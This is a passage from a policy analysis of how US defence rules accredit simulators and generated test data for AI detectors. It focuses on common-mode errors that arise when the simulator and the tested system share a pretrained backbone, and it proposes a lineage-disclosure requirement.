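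| Independent test | Assess performance in operation | No instance in common | No |

The independent set has to represent operational conditions and include examples unlike the training data. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both.

Withholding this test set keeps developers from tuning the detector to it, and the ban on pictures that appear in both the training and test sets keeps memorised pictures from inflating the score. But the ban applies only to individual pictures. A generator could be trained on the same photographs as the detector and then produce ten thousand new pictures, none of them in the training set. These would count as independent data even if well-hidden tanks were as scarce in them as in the photographs.

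Other clauses are more relevant to common-mode errors. Test plans must explain how the training data relate to the test data, including differences in provenance, and must identify which data are synthetic. Programmes must also supply data cards, which can list a dataset's sources and how it was labelled. Test organisations are supposed to negotiate contractual access to the system's trained parameters, which they would need to test whether the system and the generator share a common ancestor. However, these clauses are about the system under test, and a tester would need the same information about the generator.

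The manual also suggests differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats a disagreement as a sign of a fault. Knight and Leveson's objection to testing two versions of a program against each other also applies to this method, because two detectors with the same backbone could make the same mistake and so show no disagreement.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The exclusion seems to apply to the system under test, so an ordinary detector would still be covered if a generative model produced its test images, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning in a world model would not. Even if such a policy were covered, the ban on common instances would be hard to apply, because the policy's actions create new training situations.

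Simulations that supplement live data must go through verification, validation and accreditation. The manual's paragraph on simulation also describes an environment that combines real equipment, people operating simulated equipment, and fully simulated forces. Developers, testers and the people training users are all expected to use it throughout the system's life. Sharing it saves money and makes results easier to compare, but a policy that learned to exploit the environment's errors during development could exploit them again in the test. Testers must track the environment's hardware and software versions, but the paragraph does not require a separate simulator for the final test.

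### Accrediting the simulator

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers any digital representation that supplies official results in place of required live data, which is broad enough to include a learned scene generator. For operational tests, the service's test agency decides whether to accredit the simulator and must set its criteria, including the acceptable uncertainty, at the start.

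Major programmes get a second review from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). For programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the simulation strategy and analyses the results independently. The agency must accredit the simulator before the official runs unless DOT&E grants a waiver.

Several requirements are directly relevant to hidden failures. Testers must match the conditions of live trials and simulated runs over as much of the operating range as possible, and the two sets of results must be directly comparable. Testers must also calculate in advance how many trials they need. These rules nearly require paired trials, but testers could comply by comparing only overall pass rates.

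Testers may not validate a simulator with data that developers used to "create, fit, or train it". A developer therefore cannot check a generator against its own training photographs. The rule does allow validation with the detector's training photographs. A detector usually performs better on pictures it was trained on, so the comparison would include few real failures and reveal little about whether the simulator reproduces them. The rule also allows new photographs from the same source as the generator's training photographs, and these may have the same gaps.

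The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. Common-mode errors are systematic in this sense, but they vary from one situation to another, while the manual describes systematic errors as constant. In the worked example with easy and hard situations, the simulated pass rate is too high by 3.2 percentage points on average, but by 0.05 points in easy situations and 32 points in hard ones.

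Validation reports must include estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, even where testers have no live data. One suggested method is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. It can show how sensitive the result is to wind or lighting, but it can't reveal an error in every run.

For conditions without live data, the manual suggests sensitivity analysis, comparison with a more detailed model, or expert review. Testers may also validate parts of the simulator separately or extrapolate from physical laws, such as the one that predicts how a radar echo weakens with distance. No comparable law predicts how a neural network will respond to a new camouflage net. Testers must discuss the limitations of results from any of these methods. The manual says a lack of live data may prevent accreditation in some cases, and leaves that decision to the accrediting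 agency.

*DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) sets the minimum records required for all defence simulations. These include the simulator's version and the sources and dates of its data, but not its pretrained weights or any networks used only in the training loss. The instruction also encourages users to consider a simulator's "pedigree", meaning evidence that it is accurate and meets established standards, rather than its lineage. A simulator built on a popular backbone might look more trustworthy because the backbone has a long record of use, but the backbone's popularity also makes it more likely that the detector being tested uses the same one.

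### Applying the rules to the camouflaged vehicle

Suppose a test agency has to evaluate a company's detector for camouflaged enemy vehicles. The agency buys generated pictures from a second company, whose generator has the same backbone as the detector. Neither company has many photographs of well-hidden vehicles.

| Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Test data have no instance in common with the developers' data | Met, because every picture is new |
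| Developers do not receive the independent test data | Met |
| The test plan identifies synthetic data | Met |
| Validation data did not train the simulator | Met with new photographs of uncovered vehicles |
| Live and simulated conditions match over as much of the range as possible | Doubtful unless the live trials include well-hidden vehicles |
| Validation covers the intended region of use | Not met for well-hidden vehicles, unless the agency accepts other evidence |

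Under the Department of Defense's instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. The agency's analysts might notice that a real crew would hang the net differently. But if they judged only the vehicle's shape and markings, they could approve a picture that is still too easy for the detector.

Live trials could expose the error quickly if they included well-hidden vehicles. In the worked example, the detector fails in reality but passes in simulation in 32% of hard situations, so eight paired trials with well-hidden vehicles would have a 95% chance of including at least one such failure ($1 - 0.68^8 \approx 0.95$). If the agency instead chose trials to reflect ordinary use, where a tenth of situations are hard, it would need 91 trials for the same chance.

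The result depends on whether anyone lists camouflage as a condition to vary. A plan that varied distance, weather and time of day could look thorough and still omit camouflage nets. The Department of Defense's simulation manual requires the plan to describe missing parameters that may significantly affect the results, and to assess the root cause of uncertainty. A tester who knew about the common backbone could raise it under either requirement, but no clause requires the generator's developer to disclose it.

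If the agency can't obtain realistic nets, expert review and a second simulator may both miss the error. The agency could then refuse to accredit the simulator for camouflaged vehicles, accept the risk, or restrict where the detector may be used.

### Advice in the 2025 guidebooks

Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still improving a system. Their advice is not binding.

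The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) warns that features missing from a simulator are "particularly dangerous" for machine learning, because a model may depend on details that people would consider irrelevant. To check synthetic training data, it suggests using principal components analysis to find the main directions in which the data vary, and comparing these with the main directions in real data. It also suggests explaining the model's behaviour separately on real and synthetic inputs, much as Safaei and colleagues compared evidence maps. Both checks would work for test data too, but they need real examples of the condition being tested.

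The guidebook is stricter than the simulation manual about conditions without live data. It warns that the usual methods cannot validate a simulator where live data are absent and the system may respond in a highly nonlinear way. For example, a detector might work until a net covers the gun barrel, then suddenly fail.

The guidebook is less helpful on how developers divide their data. They commonly set aside 10–30% of a collection for testing, and may reserve part of that for independent testers. The guidebook recommends checking that the parts are statistically similar. This helps prevent a lopsided split, but if the collection has almost no well-hidden tanks, the testers will get almost none either. The guidebook acknowledges that the department had issued no official guidance on how to validate and accredit data, and had published no procedures for machine-learning models.

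The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) recommends independent, government-owned simulators to separate the evaluation from the developer's goals. This would make it harder for a contractor to adjust the simulator until its own system passed. But a government laboratory can download the same pretrained network as the contractor, so government ownership alone does not make the simulator's errors independent of the tested system's errors.

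The same guidebook encourages programmes to merge simulation for testing and training early, even before developmental testing begins. Training here mostly means training human operators, though the guidebook describes particular benefits for machine learning, where operators may help to train the model. If the model itself learns in the merged simulator, the test loses some of the separation that the guidebook recommends elsewhere.

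The guidebook also proposes using simulation to choose the live trials. It treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Systems with strong results and low uncertainty would move ahead, while the others would get more testing. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget if the simulator is sound. But a hidden failure can produce strong results with low apparent uncertainty, so the method could direct live trials away from the conditions that need them.

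### Rules and staffing since 2024

Neither manual had changed by July 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list under the department's new name, still dated both 9 December 2024 and showed no amendments, so the exclusion of reinforcement learning and generative AI was still in force. The one newer test manual in the series, from February 2026, covers cyber testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists an April 2026 amendment to the general instruction on acquisition.

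Staffing changed much more. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The department-level figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, GAO, add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The news site DefenseScoop reported 82 civilians before the cut, while a critical letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) gives 126 authorised positions. By any of these starting figures, the initial cut was more than 60%.

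The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. Service test agencies must still accredit simulators for programmes that left the list, but without DOT&E's independent analysis. Staff who remained told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. An official assigned to an unfamiliar kind of system is less likely to ask which encoder its simulator uses.

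Former officials told Defense One that the cuts to DOT&E might make its second opinions worse but might not reduce safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). The Pentagon says the cuts will save money (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026), and GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But DOT&E has removed its public annual reports from its website, so outsiders have less information about how weapons perform in tests. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, by August 2026 the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations in an earlier GAO report on test policy.

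### Dependent failures in civil safety

Civil safety standards deal with common causes of failure more explicitly. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, defines failures as dependent if the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities. When a carmaker relies on two parts being independent, its engineers must look for possible common causes, such as a shared power supply or design fault.

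The standard uses "independence" to mean both the absence of dependent failures and organisational separation between the people who do the work and those who check it. The US defence rules mostly secure organisational separation, by giving the decision to a separate agency and keeping test data from developers. They do not require an analysis of what the simulator and the system have in common.

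Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem with digital reactor shutdown systems, because the same software fault could disable every copy. NUREG/CR-6303, a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1994, compares such systems for six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, human, signal and software. A lineage record would supply the facts to compare a simulator and a detector in a similar way.

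The parallel is imperfect because a simulator does not back up the detector. The part of ISO 26262 on software tools is a closer parallel. Under it, engineers consider whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, as a simulator does when it hides failures.

### Testers' judgement or a lineage requirement

The department could leave the matter to testers. It already instructs them to tailor validation to the importance and risk of the decision, and a simulator for choosing between early designs needs less scrutiny than one that replaces live firing. A shared backbone is also little evidence of shared errors by itself. If the rules treated every shared component as a defect, testers might reject a more accurate simulator for a less accurate one built on a different backbone.

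Requiring developers to declare common ancestry between a simulator and the system it tests would also have drawbacks. Many developers start from the same few pretrained networks, so the declaration might appear in nearly every programme and soon attract little attention. Some contractors would object to revealing how they trained their models, and a reduced test office would have more documents to read. The money spent on this paperwork could instead fund live trials, which measure hidden failures whatever their cause.

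Testers cannot judge the risk of shared errors if they don't know what the detector and the generator have in common. The two may come from different companies, neither of which knows what the other used, and testers may be unable to work this out later from the finished generator. Requiring a record in the contract, while the developers still have their training files, is much cheaper than investigating afterwards.

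The record is still useful when there are live trials, because the agency has to decide where to hold them. In the example, choosing well-hidden vehicles required eight trials, compared with 91 when sampling ordinary use. If the agency knew that both models depend on the same encoder, or that neither was trained on photographs of nets, it would have a reason to pick the hard cases first.

The better option is to require disclosure and let the accrediting agency judge how to respond. The department could extend the list of data sources that its instruction already requires into a full lineage record. The system's developer would complete a record in the same format, and the agency would compare the two before approving the live trials. If it found a match, the agency would have to test the affected conditions or explain why it had not, but it would not have to disqualify the simulator.
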